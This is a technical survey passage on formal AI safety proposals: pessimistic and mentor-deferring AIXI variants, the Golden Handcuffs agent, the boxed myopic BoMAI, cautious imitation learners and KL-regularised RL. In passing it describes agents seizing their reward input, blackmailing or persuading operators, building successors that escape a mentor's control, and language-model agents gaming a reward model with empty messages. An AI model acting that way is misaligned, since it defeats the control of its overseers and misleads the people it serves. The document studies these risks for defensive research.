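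Both cases raise the question of whether a hypothesis that contains an agent must be more complex than one that only describes the world. If so, choosing the simplest explanation of the data would solve the problem. *Formal Inner Alignment, Prospectus* (2021) says that nobody knows how to prove that the hypothesis containing an agent must be more complex.

A comment on that post argues that malign hypotheses in Solomonoff induction show that people have specified the wrong objective, prior or data, because the predictor does exactly what its definition requires. Specifying all three correctly would remove the problem for AIXI, which considers every program. It might not do so for a neural network, because training searches imperfectly and could settle on a network that contains a malign agent even when a better one exists.

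## Agents that assume the worst and defer to a mentor

An agent that explores enough to overcome any prior will eventually destroy or incapacitate itself, and an agent that explores less may never learn its task. One way to avoid both problems is to let a mentor explore instead. The mentor is a person, or a program that people already trust. The agent hands control to the mentor at certain times and learns from what happens. This only helps if the agent doesn't also explore by itself, so the designers make it averse to anything new.

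In *Delegative Reinforcement Learning* (2019), Kosoy proved what appears to be the first regret bound for an agent that asks for help in order to avoid traps. The agent knows that its environment is one of a finite number, each with a finite number of states. *Safe Learning Under Irreversible Dynamics via Asking for Help* explains that the mentor doesn't have to be good at the task, as long as it takes only safe actions and has some chance of taking the best one, and that the agent can then end up doing better than the mentor. But a real-world agent can't list all its possible environments and their states. Michael Cohen has since helped design two variants of AIXI that don't need such a list.

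### The best worst case

Cohen and Hutter (2020), in *Pessimism About Unknown Unknowns Inspires Conservatism*, define an agent that starts with a weighted collection of possible worlds and updates the weights by Bayes' rule, as AIXI does. It then ranks the worlds by weight and works down the ranking until the worlds it has collected hold more than a fixed share β of the total weight. The number β sets how pessimistic the agent is. For every policy, the agent finds the collected world in which that policy does worst, and it chooses the policy whose worst result is best:

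$$\pi^\beta = \arg\max_\pi \min_{\nu\in\mathcal{M}^\beta_t} V^\pi_\nu(h_{<t})$$

Here M with superscript β is the set of collected worlds, and V is the expected future reward of policy π in world ν after the history so far, scaled to lie between 0 and 1.

Suppose three worlds have weights of 0.7, 0.25 and 0.05. A familiar plan is worth 0.6 in all of them. A new plan is worth 0.9 in the first, 0.8 in the second and 0 in the third. AIXI would take the new plan because its average value is 0.83. The pessimistic agent uses the weights only to choose which worlds to consider, then judges each plan by its worst value among them. With β = 0.9, it considers the first two worlds, which hold 95% of the weight, and takes the new plan because it is worth at least 0.8 in both. With β = 0.96, it also considers the third world, where the new plan is worth 0, so it keeps to the familiar plan.

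### When the agent asks

Without a mentor, such an agent would rarely find out whether its worst-case assumptions were correct. At each step it therefore considers deferring to the mentor. It randomly draws one world and one hypothesis about the mentor's behavior, each with a probability given by its weight. It then calculates the reward that the mentor would get in that world, and defers if this exceeds its own worst-case value by more than a random positive margin. For example, if the mentor would get 0.9, the agent's worst-case value is 0.5, and the margin is equally likely to be anything between 0 and 2, the agent defers with a probability of 20%.

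The agent also defers whenever its best worst case is 0, because every policy then has the lowest possible value in some plausible world. The designers keep the real rewards above a small positive number, so the agent defers for this reason only finitely many times.

Cohen and Hutter prove that, with probability 1, the agent's policy eventually becomes at least as good as the mentor's and the probability of deferring goes to zero. They don't give a rate for either result.

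The agent can also do better than its mentor. In one of Cohen and Hutter's examples, the mentor chooses between heads and tails by tossing a fair coin, although heads brings a reward of 1 and tails only 1/2. In the long run, the agent chooses heads more than half the time, whatever the value of β. For realistic tasks, they have only an informal argument. They expect a 99% pessimistic agent to use a pattern in its observations once it is more than 99% sure that the pattern is real, and they suspect that people very often miss such patterns.

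### Respecting precedent

The main safety result concerns events that have never happened before. An event E is any set of histories that end with an action, such as all histories in which the agent has just opened a certain valve. The designers need only a limit on the computing time and memory needed to check whether E has happened, because the agent's collection of worlds must include every world within such a limit. They don't have to define E or even think of it.

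For each event E, the collection then contains a twin of the true world μ, called μ_E, that matches μ until E happens and gives a reward of 0 forever afterwards. Until E happens, the two worlds predict the same percepts, so Bayes' rule never changes the ratio of their weights. If β is high enough, the twin stays in the set of collected worlds, and any action that would bring about E has a worst-case value of 0. The agent therefore chooses another action or defers to the mentor. The dogmatic prior keeps AIXI obedient by the same mechanism, an untested threat of hell, but here the mechanism protects every simple precedent instead of one arbitrary policy.

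The true world could lose weight through bad luck in the observations, and its twin would lose weight with it. But the chance that the true world's weight ever falls to a hundredth of its starting value is at most 1%, and similarly for other fractions. This gives the theorem. The probability that the agent is never the first to make E happen is at least

$$1-\frac{1-\beta}{c_E\,w(\mu)}$$

where w(μ) is the true world's prior weight and c_E is the ratio of the twin's weight to it. The denominator is simply the prior weight of the twin. To keep the risk below 1%, 1 − β must be at most a hundredth of that weight. If weights halve with each bit of program length and the twin takes 100 bits, β has to be within about 10⁻³² of 1.

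Cohen and Hutter point out that the mentor could act alone for a long time before the agent takes over, which would raise the true world's weight. Even if that weight came close to 1, the required β would still depend on how many bits the description of E adds. If it adds 20 bits, β has to be within about 10⁻⁸ of 1.

### Why the agent leaves its reward alone

Cohen's later argument about reward tampering depends on an agent that will give up some reward for a test if it expects to gain more. A pessimistic agent judges the test by the possible world in which the test turns out worst. If reward there depends on the state of the world and not on what the camera sees, the test loses some reward and gains nothing, so the agent declines to run it.

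Cohen and Hutter describe a computer in Oxford on which operators type in the agent's reward. One hypothesis is that the reward equals the number typed, and the other is that it reflects how satisfied the operators are. Seizing the keyboard would not satisfy them, so it has a low worst-case value. A pessimistic agent would decline to seize it even if it were 90% sure that tampering would work, provided that the second hypothesis was still in its set.

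The reassurance depends on the harmless hypothesis staying in the set. A single mistyped reward would refute a version of that hypothesis that doesn't allow for typing errors, though a slightly longer version that does would survive. Cohen and Hutter call the argument informal and don't claim to have settled the matter. In a forum post of the same title, Cohen, posting as michaelcohen (2020), adds that this behaviour probably requires much less pessimism than the theorem requires for an event like "everyone is probably about to be dead".

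### Golden handcuffs

Golden handcuffs are benefits that make a job too good to leave. Ebtekar and Cohen use the term for an agent whose rewards are all near the top of the range it considers possible. The true rewards lie between 0 and 1, but the agent's prior allows rewards as low as −L, where L is a large number the designers choose. After a long run of good rewards, the agent has little to gain from a change and a lot to lose. Squeezing the true rewards into the top hundredth of a scale from 0 to 1 has the same effect as setting L = 99, so the scale doesn't need to include negative numbers.

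This agent maximises expected reward, as AIXI does, instead of planning for the worst case like the 2020 agent. A mentor takes control when either of two conditions is met.

The first is a safety trigger. If the highest expected value the agent can achieve falls to −1 or below, a mentor chooses the next action. Values are scaled so that a constant reward of 1 has a value of 1. Suppose the agent expects a reward of 1 forever, except for a probability p that it will receive −L forever. The value is then

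$$(1-p)\cdot 1 + p\cdot(-L) = 1-p\,(L+1)$$

which reaches −1 when p = 2/(L + 1). With L = 99, a 2% chance of permanent loss is enough. If the agent otherwise expects only 0.5 per step, about 1.5% is enough.

The second condition is met at random. At step t, if no mentor is already in charge, the agent starts a period of exploration with probability t^(−1/3), which is 10% at step 1,000 and 1% at step 1,000,000. It picks one of its mentors at random and lets that mentor act for ln t/(6(1 − γ)) steps, where γ is the discount factor, the weight of the next step's reward relative to the current step's. These periods grow longer because some of a mentor's strategies yield rewards only after a while.

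The agent's caution resembles the way Wyeth and Hutter treat missing probability as ignorance. Ebtekar and Cohen mention a variant in which the prior contains no negative rewards, but the agent assumes a reward of −L wherever a hypothesis stops making predictions. The expected value is then a Choquet integral.

### Keeping up with the best mentor

Ebtekar and Cohen prove that the agent learns to compete with its best mentor, with regret of order T^(2/3+ε) over the first T steps, for any positive ε. The theorem measures regret by comparing, at each step, the value of handing over permanently to the best mentor with the value of letting the agent continue, rather than by adding up lost reward. The number of steps on which the agent falls short by ε or more grows more slowly than T^(2/3+ε). Ignoring constants, T^(2/3) is 10,000 steps out of a million (1%) and one million out of a billion (0.1%).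 The comparison covers only mentors that the agent has a non-negligible chance of picking.

The exponent comes from balancing two growth rates. If the agent explores with probability t^(−a), the time it spends with its mentors grows roughly as T^(1−a). But the less it explores, the less it learns about what would happen if a mentor took over, and the loss from that ignorance grows as T^(2a) in the proof. The rates match when a = 1/3, where both are T^(2/3), apart from logarithmic factors.

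The safety trigger adds only a finite number of steps with a mentor. Its expected number of activations over the agent's whole life is at most

$$\frac{L}{1-\gamma}\,\ln\frac{1}{w(\mu)}$$

Every non-negative reward is evidence against hypotheses that predicted a loss, so the agent gradually becomes confident that no loss is coming soon. Discounting is important because, with a universal prior, confidence that no loss will ever come can grow more slowly than any computable function.

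### How new is this moment?

The safety guarantee requires a precise definition of novelty. Ebtekar and Cohen use stopping complexity, which other researchers introduced in 2017 and 2018. Imagine a program that reads the agent's history from the beginning and has to halt at one particular moment. The stopping complexity of a history x is the length of the shortest program that reads exactly x and then halts:

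$$K_{stop}(x)=\min\{|p| : U(x,p)\downarrow\}$$

The arrow means that the universal machine U halts at that point, having read all of x and nothing after it. The related stopping probability adds up the weights of all programs that halt there:

$$M_{stop}(x)=\sum_{p\,:\,U(x,p)\downarrow}2^{-|p|}$$

Stopping complexity differs from Kolmogorov complexity because the program can read the history without having to reproduce it. A long and complicated history has a low stopping complexity if something easily described has just happened for the first time. "Halt when the robot first stands on a roof" is a short program, so that moment is very novel. Halting at the thousandth visit also requires specifying the number 1,000, so later visits tend to be less novel.

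Along any one history, the stopping probabilities add up to less than 1, so at most 999 moments can have a stopping probability of 1/1,000 or more, however long the agent lives. Some of these moments may be novel only in a technical sense. For example, a program that halts at step 2⁴⁰ is also short, so an agent with a large L will defer at that step even if nothing unusual is happening.

### The safety theorem

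The theorem establishes that there is a constant C > 0 such that

$$M_{stop}(h_{<t})\ge\frac{C}{L+1}\;\Longrightarrow\; V^*_\xi(h_{<t})\le -1$$

where V* with subscript ξ is the highest expected value under the agent's universal prior. The safety trigger therefore gives control to a mentor at any sufficiently novel moment. When the optimising policy does act, it always takes an action a_t for which M_stop(h_{<t}a_t) < C/(L + 1). So it doesn't create such a moment either.

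The proof combines two programs. One simulates an environment that fits the history so far, and the other reads the history as it unfolds and halts at some point. From then on, the combined program gives a reward of −L forever. The universal prior contains every such combination, so the probability of permanent loss is at least 2^−i × M_stop, where i is the number of bits needed to join the two programs. If i is 10 and a 20-bit program halts at the present moment, the agent must give permanent loss a probability of at least 2⁻³⁰, about one in a billion. An L of about two billion then activates the trigger.

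A corollary turns this into a statement about events. Let E be a property of histories that a program can check, and let K(E) be the length of the shortest program that checks it. There is a constant C, which doesn't depend on E, L or the history, such that the optimising policy can bring about the nth occurrence of E only if

$$L < 2^{K(E)+C}\; n\log^2(n+1)$$

For the first occurrence, n log²(n + 1) equals 1. An agent whose L is at least 2^(K(E)+C) therefore won't make E happen until one of the mentors has. If E describes a catastrophe that the mentors would never cause, the agent won't cause it either.

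| | Pessimistic agent (2020) | Golden Handcuffs agent (2026) |
|---|---|---|
| Source of caution | Worst case among the worlds that hold a share β of the weight | Expected value under a prior that allows a loss of −L |
| When a mentor acts | At random, more often if the mentor might do much better, and whenever the worst case is 0 | Whenever expected value is −1 or less, and in random periods |
| Performance | Eventually at least as good as one mentor, with no rate | Close to the best of several mentors, except on roughly T^(2/3) of the first T steps |
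| Safety | Holds with high probability and depends on the prior weight of the true world | Holds with certainty if L is large enough, whatever the true world is |

### Harms that are hard to describe

Each additional bit in the description of a harm doubles the L required. The 2020 agent has the same weakness, since a more complex event requires a higher β. "The agent opened valve 7" is a short description if the valve has its own command. "The agent misled its operators" could take a very long program to describe, and neither design guarantees much about it.

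Delayed harms are a harder case. The guarantees cover the moment an event happens, but the action that made it inevitable may have been taken years earlier. michaelcohen answers that "the agent takes an action which eventually causes E" is itself an event, which happens as soon as the agent acts. He concedes that checking for it may take much more computation than checking for E, which could put it outside the theorem's assumed limit. For the Golden Handcuffs agent, program length matters, not running time. A program that recognises an action by its later effects may need to contain a model of the world. The required L could then grow exponentially with the complexity of the world, a dependence the corollary otherwise avoids.

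Both papers define events as sets of histories, so a program has to be able to detect the harm from the agent's record of actions and percepts. Damage that leaves no trace in that record isn't an event under this definition.

### Harms with a precedent

The theorem about the 2020 agent no longer covers an event once it has happened without ending the rewards, because the observations then rule out the twin world in which the event ends them. The protection from the 2026 corollary weakens more gradually. If L is a thousand times the minimum for some event, the optimising policy can't cause any of the first 36 occurrences, though it may cause the 37th. A mentor who does something dangerous every week would soon use up that protection.

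A precedent for one act doesn't extend to every similar act. If a mentor has sent ten messages in an hour, "more than a thousand messages in an hour" is still a new event with a short description, so the agent will leave it to the mentors if L is high enough.

This also prevents the agent from doing anything new that people would welcome. Ebtekar and Cohen acknowledge that the agent can't be the first to achieve a result that is simple to describe and requires abilities the mentors lack. The AI safety researcher Rohin Shah, commenting on Cohen's post, doubts that a method can be both safe enough to rule out every catastrophe and useful enough to replace other kinds of AI without distinguishing good novelty from bad. Cohen had warned that an agent pessimistic enough to be safe might never become much better than a person. This seems to be the most serious practical objection, because people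 would want an advanced agent mainly for things they can't do themselves.

### What the mentor has to get right

In both designs, the mentor only has to know a safe action when the agent asks for one. The mentor does not have to watch the agent and intervene when something looks dangerous. Cohen and Hutter consider that kind of supervision risky because a person may not recognise a sequence of actions that leads to disaster, even if they would never carry it out themselves.

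That may still be difficult. The agent defers to the mentor in situations unlike any before, where the mentor probably has no relevant experience either, and the mentor has to continue from wherever the agent's earlier actions have led. Cohen and Hutter's coin example shows how a mentor can complete what the agent began without meaning to. An observer counts heads and tails and may become 99% sure that the coin is biased towards heads. This would probably never happen if the mentor made every choice, but it is certain to happen with the pessimistic agent, because the agent prefers heads. If β is close enough to 1, though, the agent is unlikely to make the choice that convinces the observer. The mentor will probably make it instead, by tossing a fair coin that comes up heads.

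Random exploration exposes the Golden Handcuffs agent to its mentors' mistakes for as long as it runs. The periods when mentors are in charge become rarer but never stop, and their total length grows without limit. If a mentor has a fixed chance, however small, of causing the catastrophe at each step, the catastrophe will eventually happen.

The agent might also build a successor that doesn't defer to a mentor. Ebtekar and Cohen warn that a mentor who takes control of the original agent may then be unable to stop the successor. The original agent has no reason to resist the handover because, much like a safely interruptible agent, it plans as though no mentor will ever take over. They expect their design to be more robust than an off switch because the agent's own uncertainty triggers the handover, so nobody has to notice the problem in time, but that argument doesn't apply to a successor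 built without the trigger.

### The size of the constants

The rates in the theorems look less impressive when worked out in numbers. With γ = 0.99, a reward 100 steps away still counts for more than a third as much as an immediate one, and 100 steps isn't a long horizon for a useful agent. At the millionth step, each period of exploration lasts about 230 steps and only about 100 steps separate one period from the next, so the mentors are still in charge about 70% of the time. Their share falls to about 4% by the trillionth step.

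The performance bound also contains the square of L. Suppose L = 99, there is a single mentor, and the true world takes 1,000 bits to describe. Each squared gap between the mentor's value and the agent's is at most 1, so the sum over T steps can't exceed T. The theorem's bound on that sum is higher than T, and therefore uninformative, until about 2 × 10²² steps, or some 700 trillion years at one step per second. The agent might learn much faster than the bound guarantees, but the theorem provides no evidence that it would.

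An L of 99 is also far too small for most events. Even if C is zero, covering every event that takes up to 50 bits to describe requires an L of at least 2⁵⁰, or about 10¹⁵. Ebtekar and Cohen don't calculate C. With an L of 2⁵⁰, the agent would call a mentor whenever it saw about a two-in-a-quadrillion chance of permanent loss, and the performance bound would become informative only after about 10¹⁰⁰ steps. Ebtekar and Cohen leave it to experiments to find out whether some value of L makes an agent both safe and useful.

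Nobody can run experiments on the agent yet because it isn't computable. The 2020 agent can be restricted to worlds that a computer can simulate within a time limit, but it is still far too slow to use.

### If the true world is missing

Both papers assume realizability. Plaut and colleagues identify two difficult requirements for any agent that uses Bayesian inference to decide when to ask for help: realizability, and the ability to calculate or approximate its updated weights. A finite list of possible worlds satisfies both but is often unrealistic.

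The two safety theorems differ in how much they rely on this assumption. The proof for the 2020 agent requires the true world's weight to stay high enough to keep its twin in the set, so the guarantee fails if the true world has no weight. The proof of the Golden Handcuffs theorem depends only on the programs in the universal prior that predict a loss at each novel moment, and the prior contains those programs whatever the true world is like. Without realizability, the Golden Handcuffs agent could perform badly or call its mentors constantly, but it still wouldn't be the first to cause a sufficiently simple event.

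The performance theorems have another gap, unrelated to realizability. They compare the agent with its mentor only from the agent's current position, so falling into a trap doesn't count against the agent, as with asymptotic optimality. Only the safety theorems rule out traps, and they cover only traps with a short enough description. *Safe Learning Under Irreversible Dynamics via Asking for Help* criticises this kind of comparison and uses a stricter one, in which the agent and the mentor run separately from the start. Under that comparison, an agent that goes to hell while its mentor goes to heaven falls further behind in reward at every later step.

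The paper proves that, under this stricter measure, an agent's average regret and its rate of asking for help can both go to zero. The agent has no prior over worlds. It records situations in which the mentor has shown it what to do, and asks for help when it has no record of the mentor taking the action it is considering in a similar enough situation. The result assumes that what is right in one situation is nearly right in similar ones, that the agent can measure similarity perfectly, and that it observes the full state of its surroundings. If describing a situation takes n numbers, total regret and the number of requests for help both grow roughly as T^((2n+1)/(2n+2)), where T is the number of steps. With n = 10 and T = 1,000,000, and ignoring constants, this still allows the agent to ask for help on more than half of the steps.

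## Short horizons, imitation and staying close to human behaviour

The pessimistic agent and the Golden Handcuffs agent still maximise reward over a long future, and rely on caution and a mentor for safety. Designers can instead limit what the agent optimises. The simplest way is to have it maximise reward only over the near future.

### Caring only about the present episode

*Asymptotically Unambitious Artificial General Intelligence* (Cohen, Vellambi and Hutter, 2019) describes a variant of AIXI called Boxed Myopic Artificial Intelligence, or BoMAI. It runs on a computer in a sealed room with a human operator. BoMAI prints text on a screen, and the operator types back text and a reward between 0 and 1. BoMAI acts in episodes with a fixed number of steps, and in each episode it maximises only that episode's reward. If the operator presses the button that opens the door, the episode ends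 before the door moves, and the remaining steps bring a reward of 0.

Suppose BoMAI can get a reward of 60 in an episode by doing its task. If it gave up 1 unit of that reward, it could persuade the operator to do something that would let it control its own reward and get 100 in every later episode. An agent that adds up its rewards over ten episodes would gain 9 × 40 − 1 = 359 by doing this. BoMAI counts only the loss of 1, so it does its task. It can affect the outside world only through what the operator does after leaving, and by then it has received all the rewards it cares about.

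Both the short horizon and the room are necessary. An agent with the same horizon but with an internet connection might seize control of its reward within ten steps and benefit for the rest of the episode.

BoMAI leaves exploration to a human mentor, who takes over for whole episodes. The probability that the mentor takes over is proportional to the information BoMAI expects to gain about the world and about the mentor. BoMAI's initial uncertainty is finite, so it can gain only a finite amount of information. Cohen and colleagues prove that the squares of the exploration probabilities have a finite expected sum, so roughly speaking the probability of exploring in episode i falls faster than 1/√i, which is 1% at episode 10,000. They also prove that BoMAI eventually earns at least as much reward per episode as the mentor would. Both results assume that BoMAI's hypotheses include the true world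 and the mentor's true policy.

### What the agent has to believe

The argument so far concerns the real effects of BoMAI's actions, but BoMAI acts on its beliefs about those effects. It might believe a version of the signal hypothesis from the reward-tampering argument, that its reward is whatever number ends up in a certain memory cell of the computer. It would then have a reason to trick the operator into starting a process that later changes that cell.

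Cohen and colleagues try to exclude such hypotheses by changing the prior. A program that models BoMAI's world gets a small, fixed amount of memory during an episode and unlimited memory between episodes. Its weight falls by a constant factor for each extra cell of the limited memory. A harmless program can wait until the episode ends to simulate the outside world. A program in which this episode's rewards depend on what BoMAI causes outside has to simulate those outside events before it outputs the rewards, which should take more memory. If each extra cell halves the weight, needing 100 more cells reduces a program's weight by a factor of about 10³⁰.

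Cohen and colleagues assume that the dangerous programs need more memory. Given this assumption, they prove that a severe enough penalty makes the probability that BoMAI will eventually plan only with harmless programs arbitrarily close to 1. As evidence, they report that the better agents on a public leaderboard used more memory in larger environments. This supports the general idea that larger systems take more memory to model, but it gives little support to the specific claim the theorem needs.

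The theorem doesn't specify how severe the penalty must be or when "eventually" comes. For the time before that, Cohen and colleagues argue informally that BoMAI should learn quickly that opening the door ends its rewards, because the mentor can demonstrate it. They expect BoMAI to take much longer to learn enough about the outside world, which it never observes directly, to make elaborate plans there.

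### What a sealed room costs

BoMAI can only produce text within one episode, so it can't run a company or drive a car, and someone else has to carry out whatever it recommends. Its reward depends on what the operator finds convincing, so it has no reason to prefer a correct cure for a disease to a wrong one that looks equally good. Cohen and colleagues suggest using the next episode to ask for the best argument against a proposal, so that operators gradually become better judges. They don't regard this kind of deception as dangerous, since people can keep adjusting the setup until it works. That seems too relaxed if the operators act on the answers, because a wrong reactor design can do harm even if BoMAI has no incentive to cause any.

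Cohen and colleagues take blackmail more seriously. BoMAI could threaten to damage the outside world unless the operator gives it a high reward, and since its objective doesn't depend on the outside world, it would have no reason to call off the threat. They reply that BoMAI could carry out a threat only through the operator, who can prevent the damage by doing nothing outside. This defence works only if the operator can tell which of his later actions would serve BoMAI's plan.

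### An imitator that asks when its hypotheses disagree

An agent could also have no reward and simply try to do what a person would do. The main difficulty is that a small error can put the imitator in a situation the person would never have been in, where its training data are less relevant, so it makes more errors. Earlier theory dealt with this by assuming that the environment restarts, as when a driving program gets a new car after each crash. Cohen, Hutter and Nanda (2021) drop that assumption in *Fully General Online Imitation Learning*.

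Their imitator starts with a weighted collection of hypotheses about the demonstrator's policy and updates the weights whenever the demonstrator acts. It then goes down the list from the heaviest hypothesis and keeps those whose weight is at least a fraction α of the total weight down to that point. Suppose the weights are 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1 and α is 0.2. The second hypothesis stays, because 0.3/0.9 is a third, but the third doesn't, because 0.1/1 is only a tenth. The imitator gives each action the lowest probability that any of the remaining hypotheses gives it:

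| | Action A | Action B | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| First hypothesis | 0.7 | 0.3 | 1 |
| Second hypothesis | 0.4 | 0.6 | 1 |
| Imitator | 0.4 | 0.3 | 0.7 |

The imitator asks the demonstrator to choose with the remaining probability of 0.3. The more the leading hypotheses disagree, the more often it asks. If any of them gives an action zero probability, the imitator never takes that action on its own.

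Cohen and colleagues prove that with probability at least 1 − α/w, where w is the prior weight of the true policy, the true policy never leaves the set of leading hypotheses. An α a hundred times smaller than w therefore makes this 99% certain. Let θ_t be the probability of asking at step t, and let |A| be the number of possible actions. Then

$$\mathbb{E}\sum_{t=0}^{\infty}\theta_t^3 \;\le\; \frac{|A|}{\alpha^{3}}\left(\frac{24}{w}+12\right)$$

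The right-hand side is finite, so the imitator asks less and less often, though it may never stop completely.

In a small simulation, the demonstrator worked for a travel agency and chose restaurants for three fussy clients, who would leave if the recommendations clearly didn't match their tastes. The imitator had about half a million hypotheses and an α of 10⁻¹⁴. In 20 runs of 32,768 steps each, it asked for help about 487 times per run, or for roughly 4% of the recommendations, and no client left. If the hypotheses start with equal weight, the bound is about 2 × 10⁵⁰, so the theorem explains almost none of this good result.

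The safety theorem has the same weakness. It bounds the probability that the imitator causes an event by a quantity that goes to zero as the demonstrator becomes less likely to cause it, but this bound shrinks only with powers of a logarithm. Even in a very easy case, with two actions, 100 steps, w = 0.1 and α = 0.001, the bound drops below 1 only for events with a probability of less than about 10⁻⁷⁴⁰⁰⁰ under the demonstrator. In practice, the theorem gives a real guarantee only about things the demonstrator would never do, provided that the true policy is among the leading hypotheses and the world responds the same way to the imitator and the demonstrator. Cohen and colleagues consider realizability and the choice of α the main weaknesses, since nobody knows w in advance.

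### Maximising reward while staying close to a person

A perfect imitator is no better at the task than the person it imitates. Developers of language models therefore often start with imitation, training a network to predict human text, and then train it further to get high reward, with a penalty for moving away from the original predictor. They hope that the predictor would hardly ever do anything terrible, so a system that stays close to it won't either.

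The usual measure of distance is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, or KL divergence. For a policy π and a predictor ρ, it is

$$\mathrm{KL}(\pi\,\|\,\rho)=\sum_a \pi(a)\,\log\frac{\pi(a)}{\rho(a)}$$

Base-2 logarithms give the KL divergence in bits, and natural logarithms give it in nats, each about 1.44 bits. Always taking an action to which the predictor gives a probability of 1/1000 adds log₂ 1000, or about 10 bits, each time. The total over successive actions is the average amount of evidence an observer would collect that π, not ρ, was choosing them.

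*RL with KL penalties is better viewed as Bayesian inference* (2022) gives the best policy under such a penalty. When the penalty is one unit of reward per nat, this policy multiplies the predictor's probability for each output by e to the power of that output's reward, then rescales the results to sum to one. A text that is a thousand times less likely than another becomes equally likely if its reward is 6.9 higher. An output with zero probability under the predictor stays impossible however high its reward, which makes the KL divergence attractive for safety.

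In *RL, but don't do anything I wouldn't do*, Cohen, Bengio and colleagues (2024) point out that a policy can be close to the predictor without being close to the person, because the predictor only approximates the person. Suppose a person never presses a certain button, but the predictor gives pressing it a probability of 1%. The predictor is still a good model, with a divergence of only 0.015 bits from person to predictor. A policy that matches the predictor, pressing the button 1% of the time, has zero divergence from it but infinite divergence from the person.

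### Why a Bayesian imitator constrains too little

The gap is largest in new situations. In the theorem, the predictor is a Solomonoff predictor that has watched trusted people act, and the agent maximises some utility function U, such as the sum of its rewards. Let E be an event that has never happened before and happens now. Then some policy gets more than any chosen value v below the highest achievable one, while its total divergence from the predictor over the rest of the agent's life is at most roughly

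$$\Delta = K(U)+K(E)+K\big(v\,\xi(h)\big)+d$$

bits. K is the length of the shortest program, as before, and ξ(h) is the probability that the predictor gave to the history so far. The third term appears because the policy has to search for a plan worth more than v, and the search needs that product as an input. One can choose v so that the product is a simple number. The constant d covers some standard code, and Cohen and colleagues say it is small.

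The proof again uses twins. For every hypothesis about how people behave, the universal prior contains a twin that agrees with it until E happens and then pursues U almost perfectly. The twin's program is at most Δ bits longer, so its prior weight is at least 2^−Δ times the original's. Data from before E can't change that ratio, because both make the same predictions until then. When E happens, the predictor therefore assigns at least 2^−Δ of its credence to the near-optimal policy, and an agent that adopts this policy incurs a penalty of at most Δ bits.

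Such twins kept the pessimistic agent safe, but here they work against the designers, because they give the agent permission.

If Δ is 50, the agent incurs 50 bits once, whether it then follows the policy for a hundred steps or a million. Over a million steps, that averages 0.00005 bits per step. Only a limit on the total could therefore help, and it would have to be below Δ, which nobody can calculate.

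More training data barely helps. As data accumulates, more of the simple events have already happened, so K(E) rises. But Cohen and colleagues prove that the complexity of the simplest unprecedented event still to come grows more slowly than any computable function that goes to infinity. They compare this with self-driving cars, which keep meeting unprecedented road conditions despite enormous datasets.

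Cohen and colleagues base their claim that high reward is bad on the argument about reward tampering and on other work on imperfect objectives, not on the theorem. If near-maximal reward were harmless, the theorem would just describe an agent that does its job well. Cohen and colleagues also assume that the agent is clever enough to find the policy.

Limiting total variation distance instead can be worse. This measure adds up the differences between two sets of probabilities without taking ratios. With this limit, the only actions that become more likely are those that maximise the agent's expected utility, even if the predictor is a perfect copy of the trusted person. The agent can therefore give a limited amount of probability to something the person would never do.

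### The silent teacher

Cohen and colleagues then looked for the same effect in a trained system. Their agent plays a teacher in a written conversation with a student. Mixtral-8x7B, an open language model trained only to predict text, writes the student's lines and is also the predictor the agent has to stay close to. After each student reply, a second model rates how positive the reply sounds, from 0 to 1, and the agent receives that rating as its reward. An episode lasts 256 tokens (words or pieces of words).

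A fixed penalty per token didn't work. Either the agent found a rewarding strategy and the penalty became too small to matter, or the penalty was so high that the agent learned nothing. Cohen and colleagues therefore built a network that can't exceed a given KL budget for the episode. They trained four agents with a budget of 10 nats and three with 20, and discarded one of the 10-nat agents because it had learned too little.

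The agents learned to send empty messages, because an empty message from the teacher tends to lead to an empty reply from the student, which the rating model scores as neutral, at 0.5. Empty messages are unlikely at first, so the agent uses much of its budget on the first few. After that, the predictor gives further empty messages a high probability, so they use almost none of the budget. With 20 nats, the agent also switched from double to single spacing, which fits more replies and so more rewards into an episode. A budget of 10 nats was too small for this, and the agent was only moderately successful at keeping the student quiet.

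Cohen and colleagues had GPT-3.5-turbo compare pairs of transcripts. It chose the original predictor's teaching over the 20-nat agents' in 89% of pairs and over the 10-nat agents' in 85%. It also rated the predictor "more complex/unpredictable" in 96% of the pairs with 20-nat agents and 71% of those with 10-nat agents. When the researchers made the conversations longer without raising the budget, the share of empty messages stayed about the same with 10 nats and rose with 20, so a lower average number of nats per token gave no protection against them.

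With ten nats of divergence from the predictor, an agent can do something to which the predictor gives a probability of about 1 in 22,000. Cohen and colleagues doubt that a teacher keeps answering a student with silence in even one in 22,000 real teaching conversations. If they are right, the agent is further from the people who wrote the training data than from the predictor that models them, as the theory predicts. They didn't check the data, so this is a plausible guess.

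The experiment confirms part of the argument. A trained predictor still assigned some probability to a simple behaviour that people would hardly ever show, and an agent could switch to that behaviour with a small, one-time increase in KL divergence. The theorem also relies on near-optimal policies being simple because "maximise U" is a short instruction, and the experiment didn't test this. Silence is simple whatever the reward, and it happened to score well with this rating model. The agent also didn't wait for an unprecedented event, and the outcome was rude at worst. Cohen and colleagues say that the model and the training were too weak to validate the theory directly. The result can also largely be explained without Solomonoff induction, because optimising an imperfect reward tends to find its flaws. The theory adds a reason to expect that a moderate KL limit won't prevent this and that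 better prediction won't fix it.

One commenter in the LessWrong discussion of *RL, but don't do anything I wouldn't do* suspects that strange outputs with a low KL penalty would still look strange in a high-level summary. If so, a penalty on summaries might catch them, but the commenter notes that this would need testing.

### "Don't do anything I mightn't do"

Cohen and colleagues propose replacing the Bayesian predictor with the imitator that asks for help. That imitator gives each action the lowest probability that any of its leading hypotheses assigns to it. If the person's true policy is one of those hypotheses, the imitator never gives an action a higher probability than the person does. Any policy within 10 bits of the imitator is therefore also within 10 bits of the person, and it can't take an action that the person would never take.

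In a new situation, the leading hypotheses may disagree so much that no policy is close enough to the imitator. The agent then has to refuse to act and ask a person. It also can't go far beyond human behaviour, and Cohen and colleagues accept that this limits its capability. The larger obstacle is that nobody knows how to compute a good approximation. An obvious substitute is to train several networks and take the lowest probability any of them assigns, but Cohen and colleagues are reluctant to recommend this where a catastrophe is possible, because the networks might all miss the same hypothesis.

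### A predictor without goals

Bengio, Cohen and colleagues (2025), in *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks*, would rather not build a general agent. They think imitation is also dangerous, since a system that copies people may pick up their wish to survive and their readiness to deceive, and many fast instances of it could run in parallel. Their alternative, Scientist AI, explains what people do instead of imitating them. One part generates theories that could explain the data, and another answers questions with probabilities averaged over those theories, weighted by how well each is supported. This is close to Solomonoff induction without AIXI's choice of actions.

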